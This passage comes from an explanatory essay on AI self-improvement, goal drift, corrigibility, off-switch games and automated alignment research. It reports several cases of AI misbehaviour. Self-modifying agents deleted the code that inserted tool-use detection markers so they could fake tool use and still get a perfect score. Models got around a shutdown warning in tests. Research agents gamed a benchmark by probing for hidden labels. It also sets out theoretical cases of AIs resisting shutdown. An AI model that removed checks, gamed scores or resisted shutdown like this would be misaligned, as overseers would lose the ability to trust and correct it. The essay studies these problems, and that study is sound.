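After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, up from 20.0%. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better tools for editing files and had started to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. The gains carried over to a different language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19.0% and the evolved one 59.5%. When the original agent made all the modifications, progress soon tapered off, which suggests that the evolved agents had also become better at improving themselves.

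Zhang and colleagues also tried to fix a fault in the underlying model, which sometimes wrote a fake record of running a test instead of running it. To detect this, they had the agent's code insert special markers whenever it actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the tool use was fake. The researchers told the agents not to change the markers and hid the functions that detected them.

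One agent in this experiment reduced the faking and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, by removing the code that inserted the markers. The model could still fake tool use without the check detecting it. Such cases were more common when the agents could see the checking functions.

No goal changed in this experiment. The agents couldn't edit the scoring rule or the procedure for choosing parents, and that procedure favoured the perfect score. A line of successors can therefore keep its original goal and still move away from what its designers wanted, as Goodhart's law suggests.

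Benchmark scores can also be a poor guide to an agent's potential for further self-improvement, as Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. Their system therefore rates an agent by how well its descendants do. Newer designs leave less of the improvement process fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a system in which agents can edit the procedure that produces modifications. The Red Queen Gödel Machine revises its evaluators along with its agents. Without an old test for comparison, a rising score may then mean only that the test has become easier to pass.

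### Drift in agents that learn from experience

An agent can also change without rewriting any code. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao et al., 2025) uses "misevolution" for harmful changes that arise as an agent learns from its own experience. Suppose the helpline AI saves its highest-rated calls and looks up similar ones when a new call comes in. Callers give high ratings when they get a refund, so many of the saved calls include refunds. The AI begins to offer refunds to people who only wanted their router reset, which earns more high ratings and adds more refunds to its memory.

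*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests agents for this kind of change and for a second kind that involves tools. An agent may write a tool or copy one from the internet, store it, and later reuse it on a task where the tool does harm.

Shao and colleagues suggest three possible causes. Safety training may be shallow, so later learning easily undoes it. Agents may rely too much on their own past successes and on material they haven't checked. Repeated practice at pleasing users may weaken other constraints. These effects could occur without any change in the model's goals. For example, if the refunds come from saved calls, deleting those calls may be enough to stop the refunds.

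Nobody yet knows how often agents drift when no attacker is feeding them bad examples. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) says that finding out would require harmless training material, a fixed set of safety tests, and records of which changes the system kept and which it rejected. The survey also reports a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a system can't combine continuous self-evolution, complete isolation and unchanging safety. It treats the theorem as a reason to decide what outside oversight a system needs, not as a law about how every agent will behave.

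### The arithmetic of drift

Suppose that each round of self-improvement has a 1% chance of changing the system's goal, that the rounds are independent, and that nothing restores a goal once it has changed. The chance that the goal survives *n* rounds is then 0.99ⁿ, which is about 60% after 50 rounds and about 50% after 69. To have a 95% chance of keeping the goal for 50 rounds, developers would need to cut the risk per round to about 0.1%.

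The rounds may well not be independent. Suppose developers use the same method to pass on the goal every time, and that the method has a 99% chance of always working and a 1% chance of having a flaw that changes the goal in the first round. The risk in the first round is still 1%, but the chance that the goal is intact after 50 rounds is 99%. Developers might also catch a change and reverse it. And a more capable system might be better at preserving its goal, as Omohundro's argument suggests, though it would then also preserve any earlier mistakes in it.

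The risk could also grow, because more capable successors may make larger changes that are harder to check. If the risk starts at 1% and doubles every ten rounds, the chance that the goal survives 50 rounds is about 4%.

How far small changes move a goal in total depends on their direction. If each round changes the goal by the same amount in a random direction, many of the changes cancel, and after 50 rounds the typical total is about seven times a single change. If all the changes go in the same direction, the total is 50 times a single change. Selection tends to push in one direction, because every successor has to pass the same test, which misses the same flaws each time.

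Moser and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent can pass a test at every step while becoming less capable. For example, a benchmark might have ten tasks with a time limit. The original agent can do all ten, but too slowly, so it scores zero. Each successor learns to do one more task within the limit and loses the ability to do another one at all. After five rounds, the score has risen from zero to five, while the number of tasks the agent can do has fallen from ten to five, even though no agent tried to cheat. Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the test from time to time with a longer limit, which would expose the loss. This works here because somebody knows that slow successes matter, but it would not reveal a loss in anything the ten tasks don't measure.

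### Who decides what counts as a better goal?

These calculations treat every change of goal as a loss. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thinks some revision is desirable. In a 2016 article about giving AI systems human-like values, he argues that values develop as minds do. He expects that an AI that starts with human-like values and keeps improving itself will end up with roughly the values people would reach if they enhanced their own brains.

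Suppose the helpline AI has the goal of fixing faults and discovers that some callers ring mainly because they are lonely. It could revise its goal so that a long chat also counts as a success. This change is a mistake by the old goal, because the AI would fix fewer faults, but an improvement by the new one. However, almost any change looks good when judged by the goal it creates, even one that rewards hanging up after three seconds.

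Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent would refuse the revision because it lowers the score on the old goal, and their hedonistic agent would accept it if the new goal were easier to satisfy. Neither choice would depend on whether lonely callers deserve the time, so neither agent can settle that question.

A designer could instead give the AI a broader goal, such as helping callers in ways the company would approve of if it knew the facts, and treat "fix faults" as a first guess at what that means. The AI could then revise the guess without changing the broader goal. But the broader goal would determine which revisions count as improvements, so somebody would have to choose it well and make sure it survived each round of self-modification.

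The company could also require its own approval for every revision. Developers do something like this today when they revise a model's written principles between versions. This keeps the decision with people, but they need an independent way to judge the proposal. If the AI had discovered the lonely callers, drafted the new goal and written the case for it, the manager might have little other evidence to consider.

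## Systems that are unsure of their goal and accept correction

A manager who cannot judge a proposed change to the helpline AI's goal could at least keep the power to reverse it, if the AI lets her. To make the AI allow this, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes designing it to satisfy people's preferences while starting out unsure what they are. It treats whatever people say, do or write down as evidence about those preferences. It would therefore treat "one point for each closed case" as evidence of what the manager wants, not as a definition of it.

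### Reading a stated goal as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a calculation. In its example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot to travel over dirt and grass to a target. She rewards it for arriving quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then meets lava, which Alice never considered. If it takes her reward literally, it may drive through the lava.

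Inverse reward design has the robot estimate which true goals would have led Alice to write that reward for the ground she had in mind:

P(true goal | stated reward) ∝ P(stated reward | true goal, training ground) × P(true goal)

The first term on the right is large if following the stated reward on the training ground would also serve the true goal well. There was no lava there, so a goal that penalises lava explains Alice's reward as well as a goal that ignores it. The robot keeps both goals in play, picks the route that does best under the worst of them, and goes around. (If it simply maximised the average over the goals, it would behave as if it were certain of the average goal.)

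In simulations, these robots avoided lava much more reliably than robots that took the reward literally, even when none of their inputs stood for lava. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into one of the types of ground Alice knew about.

On ordinary calls, the helpline manager's reward fits two possible goals, closing cases and solving problems. Staying silent until the phone system hangs up does well on only the first, so a cautious AI would avoid this even if no one had forbidden it. But the same caution would make it avoid unexpected good outcomes too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold, and suggest that it should ask its designer.

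### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether an AI gains by asking a person before it acts. In the game, the AI can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person either allow it or switch the AI off. The AI wants what is best for the person but does not know how good the action is.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

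| The AI's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Defer to a person who never errs | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a faultless person is never worse for the AI than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the AI thinks its action could either help or do harm. Deferring is better because the person stops the action exactly when it would do harm. An AI with this uncertainty therefore has its own reason to keep the off switch working.

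This depends on the person's choice carrying information about whether the action is good. If the person switched the AI off as often for good actions as for bad ones, the AI would gain nothing by waiting. Now suppose the AI is more confident, with a 0.95 probability that the action is good and 0.05 that it is bad, and the person makes the wrong choice 20% of the time. Acting is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5. Deferring is worth 0.95 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 20 = 7.4, so the AI stops deferring. It would defer only if the error rate fell below about 9.5%.

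Sometimes an AI should overrule a person. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. Designers also can't secure deference by making the AI doubt everything, because an AI that is too unsure is of little use. In the simulations, extra doubt reduced the AI's usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from, which is discouraging for a self-improving system.

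Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives an example in which a small chance of human error can lead an AI to act without asking. An AI assistant estimates that a hotel booking is worth between −10 and 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, and asking a user who never errs has an expected value of 40.5. If the chance of a misleading answer is above about 1.2%, perhaps because the user misspeaks or deceives herself, booking without asking has the higher expected value.

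I. J. Good proved that, under certain assumptions, free information never makes an agent expect to do worse. The off-switch result resembles this theorem, but Neth points out that deferring involves more than learning, because an AI that defers gives up the option of hearing the answer and ignoring it. Whether an AI defers depends on its prior. Designers turned to AI that is uncertain about its goal because they could not state the right goal, and they may find the right prior just as hard to state.

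Even a person who reasons perfectly may know too little to judge an AI's proposal. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an AI offers to run code that deletes files. The AI knows which version of the operating system the code suits, but only the user knows which version she has. Her refusal would therefore reflect only one of the two relevant facts, and it can be best for both of them if the AI sometimes acts without asking. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is fallible, an AI must still be uncertain of its goal if it is to leave its off switch alone, though uncertainty may not be enough.

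### When the AI expects to learn the answer

Deference can also disappear because the AI learns. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI that is unsure which of several goals is the true one and believes that people know. Suppose it has narrowed the list to two equally likely goals when its programmers try to switch it off. A compromise between the two would score 40 out of 100 on the true goal, while people working without the AI would score 70. If those were the only options, the AI would accept shutdown.

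But the AI may be able to avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then score 95. An AI that expects to learn this much has a reason to resist while it is still uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted the same gap in the off-switch game, where the person's decision is the AI's only source of information.

Learning also gives the AI some influence over its own goal. Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection* that an agent that updates its values on new information is selecting its future values. If the helpline AI uses callers' answers to learn what they want, it may gain by asking questions that lead them toward something easy to provide.

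One reply to the problem of fully updated deference is that an AI that had correctly worked out what people want would serve them at least as well by acting on its conclusion as by obeying them. *Updated Deference Is Not a Strong Argument Against the Utility Uncertainty Approach to Alignment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, also argues that the problem does not defeat Russell's approach. In a comment on the post, Paul Christiano explains that others remain worried because designers would still need a learning procedure that reaches the right answer once all the evidence is in. Many researchers doubt that anyone can write such a procedure, partly because people's behavior may fit many different values, and this doubt is why they want AIs to accept correction.

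### When the right goal is not on the list

An AI that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule multiplies each goal's starting probability by how well the goal explains the evidence, so a goal that starts at zero stays at zero. Suppose the helpline AI considers only whether callers want a quick repair or a thorough one. It could listen to lonely callers for years and still conclude only that they wanted thorough repairs. Leaving a variable out of every goal the AI considers therefore does much the same harm as leaving it out of a single fixed goal.

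*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives a starker example, in which an AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color. The AI is unsure which color that is, so it has a reason to ask, but no answer would stop it from making paperclips.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how such an error can make an AI ignore its off switch. An AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on a fact about the person's preferences. In one case in ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, and the AI values the −50 outcome at +54. It then takes the risky action whatever the person orders, and ignores even an order to shut down, because it calculates that the risky action is worth at least 2. The AI is still uncertain about the person's preferences, but it calculates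 that continuing is better under all the preferences it considers possible.

Programmers could wire in a switch that the AI has to obey. This makes the example safe again, but only until the AI finds a way to avoid the situations in which the switch works. Carey concludes that designers could rely on uncertainty alone only if the AI were uncertain about everything that could possibly matter.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) reports experiments in which robots that considered irrelevant features as well as the relevant ones still did better than blindly obedient robots. This suggests that designers should include a variable when in doubt. The paper also advises them to err on the side of obedience. Neither piece of advice helps with a variable that nobody has noticed, such as the callers' speech rhythm.

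### Making a system indifferent to its off switch

Designers could aim for obedience directly instead of hoping that it follows from uncertainty. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct, modify or shut it down. They say a system with a shutdown button should shut down when someone presses the button, do nothing to prevent or cause a press, build only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise pursue its normal goal.

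Their main candidate is utility indifference, which Armstrong introduced in *Utility indifference* (2010). Armstrong imagined a guard ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. An AI that cared about the explosion would try to take control of the detonator or the guard, so Armstrong looked for a way to make the AI indifferent to the explosion.

Suppose an AI expects to earn 100 if it keeps running and 0 if it shuts down. A bonus of 100 for shutting down makes the two equal. With a smaller bonus it would gain by protecting itself, and with a larger one it would gain by alarming people into pressing the button. In general, the bonus for an action *a* is

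*f*(*a*) = E[*U*ₙ | no press, *a*] − E[*U*ₛ | press, *a*],

where *U*ₙ is the normal goal and *U*ₛ rewards a proper shutdown. Soares and colleagues prove that such an AI shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it will not give up any of its normal goal merely to make a press more or less likely.

The same balancing gives the AI no reason to make its successors obey the button. Suppose it is writing software for construction machines, and making them obey the button would take a little extra work. If they ignored the button, *U*ₛ would be much lower after a press, but the bonus would rise to cancel the loss. The AI therefore won't do the extra work, however dangerous the machines are. A self-improving system of this kind could lose its off switch in the first round of self-improvement where keeping it took extra work.

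The AI can also gain by arranging its own shutdown. If a coin toss will give it 10 for heads and 0 for tails, it expects 5 from watching. It could instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the expected value without a press would be 10. The bonus would make tails worth 10 as well, so the AI builds the arm. An AI that could not reach its own button might do something destructive after bad luck so that people would press it.

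Soares and colleagues think a different treatment of "what would have happened" might fix the coin problem, but they see no simple fix for the successor problem. They add that "shut down" is hard to specify, because an AI that stopped all its machines halfway through constructing a building could endanger people nearby.

### Preferences that leave some comparisons open

The philosopher Elliott Thornley tries to solve the shutdown problem through the AI's preferences. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a theorem of Thornley's about an agent that has consistent preferences, plans ahead, and cares about tampering with its shutdown button only for the consequences. This agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

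Thornley proposes removing the preference by having the agent prefer one future to another only if both last equally long. Given two long futures, it would rather collect ten coins than five, but it has no preference between a long future and a short one.

The agent's lack of preference between short and long lives can't be ordinary indifference. If it were indifferent between three coins in a short life and ten in a long one, and also between those three coins and five in a long life, it would have to be indifferent between ten coins and five, and would have no reason to do its job well. With incomplete preferences, some pairs of options have no ranking, so the agent can lack a preference in the first two comparisons and still prefer ten coins to five.

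Cullen, Thornley and others tested the idea in 2026 on agents that collect coins in small grid worlds, where pressing a button changes how long the game lasts. They gave an agent less reward if it kept choosing the same length. The agents learned to choose lengths almost at random and to collect nearly as many coins as possible for each length. This shows that training can produce this behavior in simple games, but it doesn't prove that a capable system would keep it.

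Thorstad objects that the training makes an agent less useful. If a button extends a game from two steps to five, the trained agent presses it only about half the time, however many coins it could collect in the extra steps. A useful system should often prefer more time. This loss would be smaller where people, not the AI, decide how long it runs.

Thorstad also questions the theorem's relevance. His dog drops disgusting things when he asks, though it would rather eat them. Similarly, an AI that respects people's wishes may want to carry on until someone asks it to stop, then take the request as a sign that carrying on would do harm. This is a fair point about the theorem's assumptions, but designers would first have to produce an AI that respects people's wishes.

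### Ranking obedience above the task

Some recent proposals give obedience a fixed priority. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves that no single reward can meet all of Soares and colleagues' conditions across a class of environments where the AI can rewrite its own reward and some catastrophes earn a high reward. His design therefore uses five separate scores. In order of priority, they reward deferring to a person, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible changes, and doing the task.

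The weights on these scores differ so much that success at the task cannot make up for disobedience. Suppose the task score must lie between −10 and 10 and has a weight of 1, while deference has a weight of 100. Bypassing the person moves the deference score from +1 to −1, which lowers the total score by 200 points, while the AI could gain at most 20 points on the task.

In a one-round off-switch game, Nayebi proves that the AI's best policy is always to defer, keep the switch working and tell the truth, even if the person sometimes errs. A further theorem, which covers many rounds and successors, limits the probability of a safety failure, provided the AI learns each score accurately and plans nearly optimally. To show that people also benefit, Nayebi has to assume an overseer who switches the AI off whenever her information suggests that stopping would be better.

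In the one-round game, the AI defers by proposing its action and waiting for an answer, but a helpline manager couldn't approve every sentence of every call. The AI also has to recognise what is true and which changes are irreversible in situations unlike its training. Nayebi accepts this and treats it as the ordinary machine-learning problem of getting enough data and generalising from it, but that problem is unusually hard for a system that discovers things its designers never considered.

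*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines several of these ideas and treats a shutdown command as part of what a person tells the AI about her preferences. A non-Archimedean utility is a scale on which no amount of one good makes up for losing any of another. Obedience could then outrank the task even if the task's value had no upper limit, which is not possible with Nayebi's weights.

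### Would a corrigible system stay corrigible?

Christiano argues that corrigibility need not be perfect at the start. A system that is inclined, even imperfectly, to help its overseers correct it would tell them about its flaws, including flaws in that inclination, because they would want to know. Each repair would make the next one easier, so systems that start close enough to full corrigibility would move toward it.

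If this is right, the simplest calculation of goal drift, which gave a goal about a 60% chance of surviving 50 rounds, is too pessimistic because it leaves out repairs. If each round carried the same 1% risk of change but also a 50% chance of repairing a changed goal, the chance that the goal was intact after 50 rounds would be about 98%.

But repairs depend on the system still reporting its flaws. An AI that came to regard the manager's corrections as uninformed might stop mentioning the faults she would want to fix, and the 50% would fall toward zero. A utility-indifferent AI may never be in the basin, since it makes no effort to keep its successors obedient. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a version of Christiano's argument in which training rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown, and so may produce self-sustaining corrigibility. That would depend on the habit of deference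 carrying over to situations unlike those in training. As a system becomes more capable, it will meet more of these situations and have more ways to avoid correction.

Tests of current models give some support to both sides. Thorstad reviews an experiment by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, who gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models got around the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When told to allow it, two of them got around it 2% of the time or less, but the third, Grok 4, still did so 72% of the time.

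A team at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and the resistance disappeared. Much of the resistance therefore seems to have come from conflicting instructions, since the models had also been told to finish the problems. Thorstad points out that this was a single task in which continuing did no real harm. *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to turn the record of any task into a shutdown test, which should show whether models also obey in more varied situations. A model that stops when clearly told to may still build a successor that doesn't, and a test that ends at shutdown would not detect this.

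## Using AI systems to check their successors

To learn whether a successor would still accept shutdown, people have to study the successor itself, which may be too capable for them to study unaided. A popular proposal is to get help from an AI system they already trust. The trusted system would do alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and would help decide whether the successor is safe to use.

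### How the plan would work

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, describe a version inspired by the proposals of Jan Leike, Joe Carlsmith and Joshua Clymer:

1. People build an AI system that can write code and run experiments, and satisfy themselves that it isn't scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal of its own.
2. Many copies of this system work with human researchers on methods for aligning its successor.
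3. Together they estimate the probability that the successor is scheming. They also have to estimate whether people will be able to judge the successor's research, because the successor will help with the next assessment.
4. If the risk is low enough, the developers put the successor to work, and it helps assess the system after it.
5. People hand over more of the research in each round.

Under this plan, nobody has to judge a vastly more capable system directly. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, its predecessor should be able to do the research needed to align it. The first system is the only one people would have to vouch for without AI help.

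The plan could also keep safety research from falling behind. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith worries that AI will speed up work on making systems more capable while work on making them safe still depends on people, who are slow and scarce. Developers can run more copies of an AI system as soon as they have the computing power, but training another human researcher takes years. Carlsmith also argues that building an AI that does alignment research as well as top human experts is no harder than building a safe superintelligence. People who could build a safe superintelligence unaided could therefore build the AI researcher first and have its help. But this argument only compares how hard the two are to build, and doesn't show that people could tell whether they had succeeded.

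### Nine agents and a weak teacher

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an Anthropic experiment from April 2026 that tested how much alignment research AI systems could do by themselves. The researchers asked AI agents to find ways for a weak supervisor to train a stronger system, a problem much like the one people would face with a successor. A small language model stood in for people and a larger one for the successor.

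In the main task, a model had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The weak model labelled the examples, making many mistakes, and the strong model learned from those labels. The researchers scored each training method by the share of the performance gap it recovered. For example, if the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would be right 80% of the time with correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 75% has recovered three-quarters of the gap.

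The two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, recovered 97% in five days. Their work took 800 hours combined and cost about $18,000. They proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum.

The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they were free to invent new methods while the people were tuning known ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so some of their success may come from fitting their methods to the test. Results on new tasks are better evidence. The agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, where it still did about twice as well as the human-tuned methods. Their second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made the coding results worse. When the researchers tried one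 of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They tried only one method with a simple way of scoring answers, so a better attempt might succeed.

People had also done an important part of the work in advance by choosing the problem and deciding how to score it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the problem as "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has a single objective measure of success.

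Even with that measure, the agents found ways to cheat. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignore the teacher. In coding, the model had to predict whether a program was correct, but agents ran the program instead. Some worked out hidden labels by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rose. The researchers had predicted none of this, and when they patched the tests, the agents found new tricks. Some tricks even worked on a separate test with a different kind of question, which researchers often use to expose methods that exploit quirks in the data.

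In an August follow-up, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks for common failures such as deception. The best method for reducing deception also worked on a model 4.5 times as large, which is more encouraging than the result of the attempt with Sonnet 4. But Anthropic calls measuring success in alignment research "enormously challenging", and a benchmark for deception covers only the kinds its designers thought of.

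### Errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if none of the AI systems is scheming. Developers can't safely test a successor by putting it in a position to do serious harm, so they have to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply. They have no known correct answers to check those judgements against, and people may be systematically bad at making them.

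People have often judged scientific questions badly. Most nineteenth-century physicists, for example, believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory corrected them. But if developers wrongly conclude that a powerful successor is safe, they may put it to work before anyone finds the mistake. This is less of a worry with today's systems. Their failures are often easy to notice and rarely catastrophic, so developers can still learn from many of their own mistakes.

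Training can make the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose an AI's research reports contain 100 errors, and human reviewers catch 80 of them. The developers penalise the errors that reviewers catch until only four of that kind remain, but the 20 that reviewers miss are unaffected. Reviewers now find four errors instead of 80, so the research looks 20 times as reliable. The total has actually fallen from 100 errors to 24, and reviewers now miss five in six of them, up from one in five.

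An AI's errors may also be unlike the ones reviewers have learned to look for. For example, an agent might store a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test", which a person would be unlikely to do, and the model would know from the name that it was being tested. Reviewers may also have far more research to read and less time for each paper, and some of that research may rest on arguments nobody can follow. If agents start to design the measures as well, a flaw in one measure will affect all the later research that uses it.

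Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human research has undetected errors too. Their examples of false proofs, oversold results and cheating show that AI research can go wrong in ways that look convincing. The examples don't show how often this happens in alignment research, or whether people would do better.

### Evidence that fails together

A safety assessment can also be wrong when every study behind it is sound. Suppose a developer runs five tests on a successor, each of which misses a dangerous system 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, all five will miss one 0.001% of the time (0.1⁵).

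Now suppose the tests share a flaw, such as a setting that the system can recognise as artificial. If this flaw defeats all five tests at once 5% of the time, a dangerous system will pass them all about 5,000 times as often as it would if the tests failed independently. Each test can still have a miss rate of 10%, so examining the tests one at a time would not reveal the problem.

Suppose the developer starts with a 20% probability that the successor is dangerous, and suppose safe systems always pass the check.

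| What the developer knows | Probability that the successor is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| It passed one test | 2.4% |
| It passed five independent tests | 0.00025% |
| It passed five tests with the shared flaw | 1.2% |
| It also passed a sixth test without that flaw | 0.12% |

With the shared flaw, four extra tests only halve the risk that remains after the first. Five more tests of the same kind would leave the risk at 1.2%, while one test of a different kind would cut it to a tenth.

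Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all find a successor safe. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models acquire their character, and the theory is wrong, the papers may provide little more evidence than one would. AI systems doing research are especially likely to share assumptions, since copies of one model have the same weights and training. There was a hint of this in Anthropic's experiment, where the nine agents soon settled on similar ideas when the researchers didn't give them different starting points.

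Some dependencies between studies are hard to find even by comparing every pair. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, any two of these facts are independent, but together they determine the third: how the first coin landed, how the second landed, and whether they match. Dependencies can also appear suddenly. If a successor learned to influence its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't would become unreliable at once.

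Engineers who assess dangerous equipment sometimes map which pieces of evidence depend on which. Developers could do the same, but their map would include only the dependencies somebody had thought of. An AI could instead pick out a few key studies for people to check closely, though people would then have to trust its choice.

### Can people get better at judging?

Scalable oversight methods use AI to help people judge work they could not judge unaided. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue about whether a safety assessment is correct, and a person rules only on the step they disagree about. This helps if the step is easier to judge than the whole assessment. However, the disputed step might be whether an experiment on a small model is evidence about the successor, and experts may disagree about that too. Debate also best suits a chain of deductions, where one false step is enough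 to reject the argument. A safety assessment combines probabilities, so a person could rule correctly on every step and still miss a flaw that the steps share.

Carlsmith thinks it is an open question how far these methods can go. He finds it hard to see how ordinary online workers could use them to evaluate new research in string theory.

Another approach is generalisation, which means training a system on tasks that people can check and relying on it to do well on similar tasks they can't. For example, people might train a system to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it would then be good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the system will learn their faults. And if people can't judge the new tests, they can't confirm that the system is good at designing them. Anthropic hopes that better methods of weak supervision could help by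 letting people train agents on tasks that have no clear score.

Researchers can test both approaches on problems with known answers. They could ask novices to supervise an AI on work that experts can check, or give the AI a research question that people answered after its training cutoff. Success would show that a method can raise novices toward the level of experts, but not whether it could raise experts toward the level of a superintelligence.

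Carlsmith is more hopeful than Bowkis and colleagues because he thinks much of alignment research resembles ordinary science, which people have judged fairly well in the past. AI systems could do much of this work first, including experiments on oversight and generalisation. People could then use the results to check the more philosophical research, where nobody can run a decisive experiment. He also expects companies to invest in checking methods, since they want to automate other work that is hard to evaluate. But he says these methods may arrive too late, and that a scheming system might do good work on capabilities while withholding its best safety work.

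Doing the experimental work first is sensible, but the two kinds of research are hard to separate completely. An experiment can show that a method makes one model more honest. Researchers must still judge whether it will do the same for a more capable successor, and Bowkis and colleagues worry about that kind of judgement.

### The last human decision

Conitzer calls full automation of alignment research "a contradiction in terms". If people build a system to do all the remaining research and then step back, building that system is their last piece of alignment work. The system might later correct their mistakes, but only if they had already made it good enough to recognise those mistakes.

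Conitzer considers a possible exception in which the system consults simulated people as it goes along. Nobody can simulate a person faithfully today. An unfaithful simulation would depend on the system's own learned model of people, which is part of what its designers were trying to get right.

Under Carlsmith's proposal, an AI could do research at the level of top experts while people still evaluated the results as they appeared and intervened when they found a problem. Conitzer doubts that people could keep up if self-improvement accelerated sharply, because the process might be too fast or the judgements too complicated. Developers would then have to slow the research down or let it continue unchecked. He thinks some automated alignment work would be better than none if self-improvement went ahead anyway, but he compares relying on it to a "Hail Mary", a desperate last throw in American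 football.

### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

People outside a laboratory can check its work without sharing all of its assumptions or its commercial interests. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its own models, and METR has reviewed parts of them.

An outside reviewer can find gaps in a developer's evidence, as METR (2026) did in a review published in May. Anthropic had concluded in February that there was a very low risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR found that the evidence, which included a survey about how the model was used, did not adequately support that conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

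Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment, the risk that models pursue goals their developers did not intend. This is a small version of the plan to have AI check AI. The report bases its case against severe hidden misalignment partly on experience with earlier models and partly on tests of the new ones. It also warns that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, in which case both kinds of evidence could be unreliable at the same time. Anthropic now rates misalignment risk as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

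Outside reviewers depend on what the company lets them see and publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing.

METR had much more access for its November review of the section on automated research. It could use figures from the private report to check the public statement that AI was not yet doubling the pace of Anthropic's research. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Mowshowitz quotes the view of METR's Ajeya Cotra that Anthropic seems to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

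Anthropic could again remove confidential information, but METR had the right to disclose any removals and say whether the findings depended on the removed information. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing, but they have to rely on METR's judgement of that evidence.

METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. It could find mistakes in how Anthropic interpreted its data, as it had in May, but it would probably have missed anything about a model that Anthropic's tests had missed.

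The August report covers the period through July 15, and METR published its review sixteen weeks later, on November 5. By then Anthropic had published the safety documentation for a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Brinsa points out that if models help build their successors, oversight has to happen during the delay before outsiders learn of an advance.

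## What data about human behaviour can reveal about human values

Anyone who checks a successor, whether METR or another AI system, needs some account of what people want the successor to do. Rewards, lists of prohibitions and long documents all leave things out. Hibbard (*Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, 2015) argues that people cannot adequately describe their values in any set of rules, so AI systems should learn those values statistically. People leave a vast record of what they choose, say and approve of, and a capable system could study all of it.

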